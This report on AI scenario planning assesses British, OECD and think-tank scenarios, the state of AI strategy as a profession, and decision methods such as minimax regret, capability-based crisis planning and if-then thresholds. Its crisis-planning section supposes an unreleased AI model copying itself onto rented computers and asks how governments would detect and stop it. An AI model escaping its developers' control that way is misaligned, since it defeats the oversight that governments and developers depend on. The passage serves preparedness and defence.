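| Lowest capability | "AI Disappoints": somewhat better than in the early 2020s | "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier": better than experts at software engineering and cybersecurity |
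| Highest capability | "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge": highly capable general systems | "Take-Off": better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Most favourable future | Left out on purpose | "Augmented Growth": an economic boom with people still overseeing most tasks |

GO-Science's mildest scenario now assumes more capable AI than it used to, although "AI Disappoints" and the newer "Slow Burn" both score 1 out of 5 for capability. "Slow Burn" assumes AI that writes nearly all code, works as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, and helps to discover drugs. GO-Science states that even a score of 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026.

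Events had overtaken "AI Disappoints" four years before the year in which it is set. In the scenario, investors are looking for the next big development. In reality, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. METR's 50 per cent time horizon grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

That miss does not discredit the 2023 set, because the other four scenarios assumed more capable AI. A department that tested its plans against all five would still have considered something like the present, but one that treated "AI Disappoints" as the safe, moderate assumption would have been badly prepared.

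### "Slow Burn" and the autumn of 2026

"Slow Burn" describes 2030 in a world where AI progress slowed from 2028. AI beats experts at tasks where a computer can check the result, but it still has limited ability to produce novel insights, complete open-ended tasks and retain skills it learns during use. It supports scientific discoveries but doesn't drive breakthroughs by itself.

The limit on novel insight already looks outdated in mathematics, since Claude and Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a proof Terence Tao had expected to require new ideas.

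The scenario could be defended on the grounds that Alpöge was involved, so the AI did not make the breakthrough alone. This defence is weaker for the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which a language model resolved in May, a month before GO-Science published. A better defence is that "Slow Burn" already expects AI to outperform experts in fields where results can be checked, and computers can check mathematics. But the scenario makes no exception for those fields when it describes AI as limited at novel insight.

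The other limits have held up better. AI agents still did poorly on open-ended questions in the 2026 tests of automated research. GO-Science puts breakthrough insights at level 5 of its capability scale and difficulty with open-ended tasks at level 1. In late 2026, AI fits both descriptions, depending on the subject, so a single score cannot describe it.

A planner can correct the sentence about insight and keep the rest of "Slow Burn", because most of it does not depend on whether AI can prove theorems. In the scenario, firms still limit what AI may do without supervision, for reasons of law, reliability and public acceptance. Accountancy is one of the sectors that lose most jobs, especially junior ones, and the few new roles include auditing AI. The college should take this seriously because "Slow Burn" is the mildest of the five futures for workers.

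Other details would do more damage to the scenario if events overtook them. It assumes that AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and that progress slows after 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right that automated researchers will arrive in 2027, the reason for the slowdown becomes doubtful, and planners would need to rebuild the scenario or drop it.

### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

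In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of AI trajectories that includes one called "Progress Stalls". Progress continued after publication, as METR's rising time horizon and the later mathematical results show. A stall could still begin in 2027 or 2028, but it would begin with AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. A ministry that uses this trajectory should therefore still plan for a stall, but assume that it happens at a higher level of capability than the trajectory describes.

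The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published the five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in July 2025, using evidence up to April of that year. One part accurately describes how companies keep releasing better reasoning models until early 2026, and how these models excel at mathematics and coding, where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also describes a future in which AI fails to deliver the economic change investors were promised, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up.

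Investors have not lost interest so far. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and its shares now trade publicly. But revenue can grow quickly until shortly before a crash, and "Slow Burn" places its own market correction in 2028. A planner should therefore treat the funding collapse as still possible, but should not count the accurate technical passage as evidence for it.

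### How to score a scenario

Counting correct claims gives too much credit for obvious ones. The grader of "What 2026 Looks Like" borrowed a method that scores each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplies the two. A correct prediction of something generally known scores 2, and one with no trend behind it scores 10. Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 3.37, compared with 2.50 for those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study. But Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, which is much harder.

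The method is also flawed because it scores every wrong claim zero, whether the claim was reasonable or foolish. Assigning probabilities to claims handles this better. Suppose someone who believes a scenario gives a claim a 60 per cent chance, and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. If the claim comes true, the result favours the believer by 6 to 1. If it fails, the result favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. If they had given it 95 and 90 per cent, the claim coming true would hardly favour either.

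This limits what we can learn from the early successes of *AI 2027*. Its description of how developers train a chatbot was already true at publication, and the AI Futures Project calls it an easy prediction. Believers and many sceptics expected better coding agents in 2025. They disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research, and that part of the story is still in the future. Kokotajlo expects that later part to be harder to predict than the period his 2021 essay covered, because it involves more technological changes.

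If an author includes a disclaimer that a scenario is only a possibility, one failed prediction shows little, but the author also deserves little credit for a success. Planners can still ask whether the scenario included the important causes and whether reading it alerted them to something they had overlooked.

A set of scenarios needs a different test, because five scenarios that range from very weak to very strong AI will almost always include something close to what happens. GO-Science therefore deserves no credit just because 2026 resembles parts of its 2023 set. A better test is whether something important happened that none of the five allowed for. For example, the 2023 set left out futures with high global cooperation, so a strong international agreement on AI would have left its users unprepared. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios, which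 shows demand but is little evidence that any department made a better decision.

Selective memory also distorts the record. If a hundred people had written AI scenarios in 2021, and each had a 3 per cent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. Journalists would interview whoever did and forget the rest. Kokotajlo argues that moderates have done worse than enthusiasts over the past decade, though he names a few enthusiasts who expected AGI too early, including Dario Amodei. He may be right, but he is relying on examples he remembers, and nobody has a full list of either group's predictions.

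The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids this problem by publishing grades for all its past forecasts. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, a success rate of 48 per cent if only the first group counts as successes. That is better than it sounds, because most of the forecasts concern unusual events within the following year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Always predicting that nothing unusual would happen would often be right, but it would not help anyone prepare.

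*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement than the essay he first became known for. It was famous before most of its events were due, so nobody can have picked it out afterwards for being right. But its fame may also affect what happens. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview while discussing an AI arms race with China. If American officials act on its account of that race and its political claims later prove right, it would be harder to credit the scenario with foresight.

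## Has strategy and scenario work progressed as a profession, and what holds it back?

Daniel Kokotajlo's record rests largely on his own judgement, which a ministry or college cannot teach to its staff. A profession makes good work less dependent on individuals. Bookkeepers, for example, learn common rules and pass exams, and an outside accountant can check their books. People who write AI scenarios, or work out how governments and companies should respond to them, could have a similar profession. The table lists six signs of such a profession that outsiders can check.

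| Sign of a profession | What would count | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Separate teams follow similar steps | Partly |
| Training | Courses or supervised posts teach the work | Growing, but mostly short |
| Independent replication | Outsiders rerun a model and report its errors | Rare |
| Scored track records | Authors publish dated claims and someone grades them | Begun, often by the authors themselves |
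| Stable institutions | An organisation can lose a grant and carry on | A few large ones |
| Use by decision-makers | Someone can name a decision that the work changed | Many requests for advice, few clear cases |

### From "disentanglement" to "strategic clarity"

In 2017 a manager at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute argued that many talented people wanted to work on AI strategy but few could find anything useful to do, because the questions were too entangled. For example, whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory depends partly on whether other countries would respond with their own, and that depends on how far they trust each other and how soon they expect powerful AI. The manager called the work of separating such questions, so that other people could study them one at a time, "disentanglement research". Most policy proposals would have to wait until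 this was done, because they could start an arms race that would be hard to stop.

The manager had seen very capable people fail at this work and knew of no good predictor of success except past success. That makes it hard to build a profession, because people can't teach a skill they recognise only in the finished product. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

Luke Muehlhauser, who drew the 2012 probability tree, later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021), he wrote that the field lacked "strategic clarity", meaning nobody understood the situation well enough to tell which intermediate goals would make a good outcome more likely. Few people had both the right skills and his concern for the very long-term future. It was also hard to design research projects that would identify the right goals, especially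 for researchers who did not share that concern.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because a growing field has more opinions. Agreement is not strictly necessary, since a funder can support two groups with different plans if neither undermines the other. But each group still needs a clear reason to think its own plan will help.

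In 2022 Muehlhauser added that papers of under 100 pages rarely improve anyone's understanding of the whole situation, because they leave too many objections unanswered. The analyses he learned most from often took one to five years of full-time work. His example was Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. It took until around the eighth paper, some two years in, for Muehlhauser to see that Khan had dealt with most of the important objections. One reader replied that research normally advances through short papers that others criticise and build on. Muehlhauser thought this almost never worked in AI strategy, because a new author lacks the previous author's background knowledge.

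Another reader, who had helped governments plan for the long term, doubted that anyone had seriously tried. They had looked for lists of possible goals, scenario exercises and tabletop games, and found very few. Staff at several institutes said that such policy research was not happening or was another organisation's job. Yet the reader had found some useful goals without much difficulty, such as making clear who is responsible when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of work existed in private and had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with it.

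Keeping work private may be part of the reason, because outsiders cannot correct or build on analysis they never see. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes an attempt to improve strategic clarity in late 2022, when researchers surveyed 229 people who knew the field, of whom 107 replied. At first, readers had to request access to the results.

### What has grown since 2024

When Convergence Analysis launched as a research institute in 2024, it complained of a "serious dearth" of research on AI scenarios. It argued that neither AI expertise nor forecasting gave reliable predictions, but that scenario planning could still help people choose among goals. Its AI Clarity programme planned to collect published scenarios, find the factors on which they differ and combine those factors in new ways. It would then look for strategies that reduce the risk of catastrophe in every plausible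 scenario.

Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports that the institute had nine staff and produced ten articles and reports under the programme that year. One compared three strategies (cooperative development, seeking a strategic advantage, and a worldwide moratorium) under different assumptions about when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe. The institute also founded the AI Scenarios Network, which has more than 30 members. In October 2024 it brought 25 economists, policy experts and forecasters to Boston to work through three scenarios for 2030.

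This is roughly what Muehlhauser's reader had been looking for, but its effect on decisions is harder to see. The influence on governments that Convergence Analysis describes came mainly from concrete proposals, such as one for a register of AI models. The EU adopted some of that proposal's wording in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Scenarios rarely contain wording that officials can copy into a rule.

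Larger organisations have grown too. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the AI governance institute expanded its research team from 11 people to 17 during 2025, and a record 74 people took its three-month fellowships. RAND's *The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of crisis simulations. Britain's GO-Science, the OECD and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, have all published AI scenarios this year, although CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) presents its findings as preliminary.

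The AI Futures Project has moved from describing dangers to proposing how to avoid them. In July it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) calls one of the few attempts to say in detail what kind of future with AI people should want. To test one of the plan's concerns, Kokotajlo had asked an audience of about a hundred, some 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which leaves one month for extra safety work. A show of hands is weak evidence, but few strategists outside the companies have better evidence on these questions.

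Methods have become more alike. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) both used versions of morphological analysis. CFG staff also met other scenario writers regularly through the AI Scenarios Network and exchanged ideas informally with the *AI 2027* team. This contact spreads good practice, but it also makes agreement between teams less informative. For example, two of the four people who wrote CFG's scenarios, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), Bengüsu Özcan and Daan Juijn, also helped to write a RAND report on Europe and AGI, so a minister who consulted both would be hearing partly from the same people.

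Training has grown mostly through short fellowships. GovAI's 74 fellowships add up to about 18 years of full-time work, but each lasts only three months, and Muehlhauser estimates that a solid analysis takes one to five years. Former participants in GovAI's programmes have gone on to jobs at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute, but most of them probably work on AI governance in general. There is no common course or qualification for people who build scenarios.

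### Who checks the work?

In the fullest assessment of the neighbouring field of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues found few independent models and few people building them. Critics had examined the assumptions behind Cotra's biological anchors, but nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the results of such models, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Much of the literature appears on blogs, forums and prediction platforms instead of in academic journals. Scenario planning in general has a milder version of this problem, because its peer-reviewed literature is growing but appears mostly outside the main management journals.

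Language models drafted most of that RAND review. The four authors supplied outlines, directed the work, and checked and revised the drafts. They found citations with the wrong year, quotations credited to the wrong person and references to papers that did not exist. Finally, each author independently checked every reference. The review is therefore probably reliable on particular facts. Its overall picture calls for more caution, because the models were trained partly on the same blogs and forums they were summarising, and their drafts may reflect the field's views about what matters.

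In late 2025, the people who built AI forecasting models did most of the checking themselves, and outsiders have done more since. John Crox found the main error in Cotra's and Davidson's models, and two other teams have run the AI Futures Project's model with their own numbers. Running someone else's model is easier than building a competing one, but it doesn't fix mistakes in the model's structure.

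Few AI scenarios have been reviewed as closely as GovAI researcher Luca Righetti's estimate of how much AI could add to the risk of bioterrorism. If AI let many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar medians, although all were very uncertain. They had all read the same argument, so their estimates are less independent than eleven separate studies would be.

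Scored track records have also begun to appear. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenarios, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the first grades to business readers. Grades from an independent party would be more credible.

### Nothing to learn from yet?

One common explanation for slow progress is that nobody can tell whose forecasts of AGI were good until it arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

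People can still learn from questions that are resolved sooner. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress in both years, but by the second year machine learning researchers had become better at judging how uncertain to be. Feedback evidently helped the group that understood the subject. It is unknown whether the improvement carries over to a question like "When will AI transform the economy?"

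Climate modellers have the same difficulty, because nobody has seen the climate of 2100. They run their models on past decades to check that the models reproduce the warming that occurred, and many separate groups run the same experiments and compare results. Each group also calculates how much warming would follow from several agreed emissions paths, rather than predicting which path governments will choose.

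AI forecasters could copy much of this. They could agree on a few assumptions, such as a 60-day wait before each new AI system helps with research, and run them through several independent forecasting models. They currently have too few such models for the comparison to mean much. Climate modelling also took decades and large research communities to develop, and the physical laws it relies on don't change while people study them.

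### Questions nobody has defined

Vague questions would slow the field even if results came in every month. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, in which researchers do not yet agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. The Future of Humanity Institute's manager said much the same in 2017. If they are right, more data alone may not settle the disputes.

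Defence planners avoid part of this problem by choosing plausible, serious and demanding contingencies and planning a response to each without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Defence planning depends on knowing what would count as success. A general planning to defend an island knows that losing it is bad. Muehlhauser's colleagues could not agree on whether faster AI progress was bad, so listing contingencies would not have helped them decide what to aim for. The method therefore suits a ministry preparing for a specific danger better than a funder deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

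### Secrecy

The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research is in company records, such as those showing whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code and how many experiments AI agents ran. Outsiders rarely see these records. Defence planners also depend on secrets, but a government can give its own planners security clearance. AI strategists outside the companies have no regular way to get similar access. METR came close when it spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but Anthropic removed some of the most important evidence before publication.

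Access can also compromise the people who get it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they make predictions about. They also suggest that companies record AI's contribution to research in a standard format, so the companies could later share these records with regulators.

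Secrecy probably did little to slow strategy and scenario work before 2020, when AI had little influence on its own development and companies published more of their research. It is a much bigger obstacle now, because the date of transformative AI depends heavily on what happens inside a few laboratories.

### Money, people and employers

In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute had four administrative posts to fill and too few managers to make use of the researchers who wanted to join. In 2021 Muehlhauser had money to give away but could not find enough projects that met Open Philanthropy's standard. By early 2025 Convergence Analysis was short of money instead. It had raised about $800,000 in 2024 against a budget of $950,000, expected to run out in June, and needed another $440,000 to reach the end of the year.

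These cases are more compatible than they seem. A funder who does not know which goals are worthwhile will hesitate to fund work on any of them, including work that might identify the right ones. Small institutes then live from grant to grant. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, supplied about 45 per cent of what Convergence Analysis raised in 2024, so a change in that donor's priorities could have cost the institute nearly half its new income. An analyst with six months of funding also has little reason to begin a five-year study.

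RAND is much more financially secure because it can draw on other income, and it paid for its games on economic disruption itself. For another set of games, RAND lists seven philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also published Davidson's model. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. But if most of the money comes from a small circle of donors who already take AGI seriously, sceptical research may never get started, even if donors don't interfere with the research they fund.

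More government funding would help with both problems. GO-Science can update its scenarios without donors, as long as ministers continue to want them.

### Work that goes out of date

A five-year analysis that began in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would be finishing now, and most of its technical chapters would have needed several revisions. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of experts, appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year. Experts recruited by GovAI to forecast biological risks expected AI to pass certain thresholds only after 2030, but it had already passed them.

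Some groups now revise their work continuously. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) is a "living outlook" covering the next 36 months. AI tools scan the news for it, and experts review what the tools find. The experts last reviewed the outlook on 6 August. METR has since reported faster progress at Anthropic, so even four months can be a long time between reviews.

Analyses that separate their structure from their numbers are easier to update when conditions change. An analyst could update Davidson's model, for example, by changing only the growth rates. A scenario written as one continuous story is harder to update, since a change in the first chapter can affect all the others. Rapid change is therefore a good reason for the field to write fewer finished narratives, but a weaker excuse for having so few models that others can update.

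### Weak links to decisions

Planners may also ignore good work. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because a forecast seldom shows what difference a decision would make. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance will naturally want to know whether a new law would reduce it to 10 per cent or only to 19. Forecasters who answer that question are more likely to influence the law. The review adds that planning based on forecasts rarely develops without direction from senior officials.

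Europe shows that attention from senior leaders is not enough to prepare for advanced AI. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* nevertheless finds Europe underprepared. It recommends that she commission an official report on AGI with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Such a report would have a reader with the power to act on it, and most scenario writers have no such reader.

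This obstacle seems easier to remove than the others, because an organisation can remove it alone, without better data from AI companies or a settled definition of AGI. The college could ask its scenario consultant to work directly with the committee that will vote on the building, and to state what would have to be true for each member to change their vote.

### Should some strategy wait for better AI?

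If AI will soon do much of this work, building a profession slowly may be the wrong aim. Researchers at Forethought argue that, because there are more open questions than people to study them, researchers should concentrate on those that affect decisions in the next few years and postpone many others. At some point AI will multiply the world's capacity for strategic research, perhaps a hundredfold, and later researchers could then redo today's work on distant problems with little effort. Their rough guess is that this is five years away, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years.

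They would postpone questions such as how to divide other galaxies or what laws should govern relations with superintelligent agents. They would work now on which checks on political power will stop functioning as AI takes over more jobs, and which kinds of work to automate first. Even for a question that can wait, they recommend a low-effort first attempt in case the help does not come.

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the reasoning but thinks it justifies a smaller change. If there is a probability *p* that AI will do so much work on a topic that today's effort becomes almost worthless, today's work keeps roughly 1 − *p* of its expected value, or half if *p* is 50 per cent. Topics often differ in importance by more than a factor of two, so an important question about the distant future can still deserve attention before a minor one about next year.

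The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing researchers among topics. If the value each additional person adds is inversely proportional to the number already working on a topic, the number assigned to equally important topics should be proportional to 1 − *p*. With 16 researchers and three such topics, with *p* at 0, 50 and 90 per cent, ten people should work on the first, five on the second and one on the third.

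Ord also doubts that *p* exceeds 90 per cent for many topics. The best tools may be available only inside AI companies, and AI might become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. New ideas also take time to spread, so people may need the answers earlier than expected. Forethought replies that very high probabilities are reasonable for some questions, much as people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space travel before anyone reached the moon. It also suggests asking where present effort makes the most difference. That could be in futures where AI's help comes too late, but Forethought is unsure.

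Recent tests give some support to Ord's worry about uneven progress. AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic but is still weaker than experienced researchers at judging which research is worth doing. AI may therefore create urgent strategic problems before it can judge which ones matter. It can already summarise a large literature under close supervision, as the RAND review shows, so strategists could hand over that work now and use the saved time for judgement.

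Better advice later would also not shorten the preparations. A health ministry needs years to set up monitoring for new diseases, however quickly an AI system can design the programme. The college could wait for a better adviser to work out the details of its 2032 syllabus, but if its lecturers need three years to qualify as auditors, they have to start by 2029.

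## How can planners act when they cannot tell which scenario is right?

The college will probably have to start retraining its lecturers before anyone can tell which of its four scenarios has begun. Researchers have seldom tested whether scenario planning leads to better decisions in this position, though its supporters believe it does.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Some of the evidence comes from experiments with management students. Paul Schoemaker found in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that after working through scenarios, students gave wider ranges for quantities they were unsure of. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so this is usually an improvement. Meissner and Wulf found in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that scenario planning made people less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded and improved the quality of their decisions.

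In Philip Tetlock's exercises, by contrast, scenarios made experts' probability estimates worse. Both findings can be right, because someone can become usefully less sure of one future and still overestimate the probability of each new one.

None of these experiments followed an organisation for years to see how its decisions turned out. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because a company that can afford a scenario team probably has other advantages. Each company also lives through only one future, and a preparation that looks wasted in that future might have saved the company in another.

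Governments have learned that a narrow set of scenarios can leave them badly prepared. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not allowed for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms can spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

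### Choosing a plan without choosing a future

Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases where nobody can supply trustworthy probabilities. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They simulate it in a large number of possible futures and look for conditions common to the futures where it fails. Then they change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They want a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none.

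Analysts can compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the college has three plans. Under plan A, it immediately switches to teaching students to check AI's work. Under plan B, it constructs the building and keeps teaching bookkeeping. Under plan C, it rents rooms and teaches a mixed course. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of euros, with regrets in brackets, for futures in which AI takes over bookkeeping at different speeds.

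| Plan | Fast | Medium | Slow | Largest regret | Expected payoff if fast is 80% likely and the others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: teach checking | 8 (0) | 5 (1) | 2 (7) | 7 | 7.1 |
| B: build | 0 (8) | 5 (1) | 9 (0) | 8 | 1.4 |
| C: rent and mix | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 | 6.0 |

Plan C earns within 3 million of the best plan in every scenario, so it is the minimax regret choice. But a college that trusted the forecast in the last column would choose Plan A, which earns 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1 million on average.

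The college doesn't need an exact probability to choose between them. If the medium and slow futures are equally likely, C has the highest expected payoff whenever the chance of the fast future is between about 14 and 56 per cent. Two advisers who put that chance at 20 and 50 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would choose C. If a third says 70 per cent, the disagreement is worth spending time on, because C would no longer be the best choice at that estimate.

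The result also depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose the college overlooked one in which the tax authority introduces separate licences for bookkeepers and for people who check AI, and the mixed course qualifies students for neither. In that future A earns 3 million, B earns 7 million and C loses 2 million. C's largest regret rises to 9, while A's stays at 7 and is now the smallest.

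Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so an unlikely future can change the choice as easily as a likely one. If the first three futures are equally likely, C still has the highest expected payoff as long as the chance of separate licences is below about 13 per cent.

An analyst using robust decision making would try to fix plan C before rejecting it. The college could teach the two subjects as separate courses that students may combine. If this change cost 1 million in each of the first three futures but raised the payoff under separate licences from −2 to 3, the new plan's largest regret would be 4, lower than that of any original plan. The college would then have gained more from finding the overlooked future than from the rule for choosing among plans.

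### Preparing for crises without ranking them

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these rules exclude the kind of unfamiliar danger that advanced AI could bring.

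One proposal is capability-based planning, which American defence planners already use. Officials ask what a government would have to be able to do in a crisis. For example, they can work out who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down. They can do this without agreeing on how likely the event is.

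The pilot study covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, the researchers chose three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The axes for cyber threats are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers chose the most severe one.

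They then rated government capabilities, such as cutting off a deployed model, against each scenario. Three questions act as gates, with yes-or-no answers:

1. Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?

One three-point scale measures how effective the capability would be, and another measures how much harm the government would do by using it. Because the ratings stay separate, governments with different priorities can apply different decision rules to them.

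| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

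Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. But coordination seldom ends a crisis by itself, even though almost every scenario requires it, so mobilising institutions satisfied the decisive-only rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model.

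Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, with no substitutes, so a government that built only half of them might gain very little. Even if it built all 12 and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them worked. Biological scenarios had fewer indispensable capabilities, and existing institutions could improvise more of the response.

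The rankings are weak evidence, because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They also compared their scenarios with GO-Science's five futures for 2030 and found that each scenario was possible in at least two of them. They take this as a sign of robustness, but few of the scenarios fit "Slow Burn", and a capability that is useful in two of the futures may not be useful in the other three.

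The first practical recommendations, which depend less on the ratings, are that governments name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency. In both the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built these networks of contacts after the trouble had started.

### Signposts and thresholds

A government can use this method to decide what to prepare, but not when to pay for the parts it cannot yet afford. To decide when, it needs signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance as reasons to revise a plan. The college might decide to stop admitting bookkeeping students if local job advertisements for junior bookkeepers fall by a third in a year, and to start retraining lecturers as soon as the tax authority opens a consultation on unsigned accounts.

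An if-then commitment ties a signpost to a particular action. An AI company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without stronger safeguards. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point, and before the company has a product to sell, it decides who must act.

People can still dispute whether a model has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm a crossing. A company that would lose revenue by admitting a crossing has a reason to question the test. A company's response can also depend on its rivals. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its competitors. A commitment could reduce disputes about crossings by naming an independent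 judge in advance and requiring the safeguards whenever that judge cannot rule out a crossing.

A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock (2026) use this case in *Radical Optionality* to argue that legislators should let an agency set and update such definitions, because changing the figure in SB 1047 would have required a new law.

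If AI improves quickly, even a well-chosen threshold may give too little warning. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its METR time horizon reaches 64 hours. Testers measure it every three months, and the government needs six months to act on a result, so the threshold for action must be the level AI reaches nine months before it becomes dangerous. If the horizon doubles every four months, that threshold is about 13 hours. If it doubles every two months, the threshold is just under 3 hours, a level that AI passed between August 2025 and February 2026. Each month spent disputing the test result would require an even lower threshold.

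Triggers with low thresholds cause more false alarms. A government can limit the harm from these by tying early triggers to minor steps, such as drafting emergency powers, and saving major steps for later triggers. It also has to shorten its response time, which it can do only before an alarm.

### Spreading effort across early and late dates

Some useful preparations, such as training specialists and founding research fields, take years, so whether to start them depends on when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that planners should pick neither an early date nor a late one, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range.

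Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. Even people known for early forecasts had wide ranges when he wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, estimated when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 28 per cent chance to the current American presidential term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after that and 24 per cent to any later date. By these estimates, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two cases out of three.

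Officials who hear such a wide range of dates may choose whichever one suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others may wait until the uncertainty is resolved, but by then only hurried and blunt responses will be left.

Ord recommends a portfolio of work that covers both early and later arrival. Society as a whole should do more to prepare for early arrival, when it would be least ready. People who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that need five years or more. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the field, which would leave plans built around today's leading companies of little use. China may also make its own advanced chips by then, and voters may demand rules that are unthinkable today.

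Ord discounts slow projects by the chance that they come too late, in the same way as research that AI may soon redo. He puts that chance at one in five for a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. A slow project that would do three times as much good as the best quick one remains the better choice until its chance of coming too late exceeds two-thirds. Ord adds that quick work on AI safety may deserve extra weight now, because few people are doing it.

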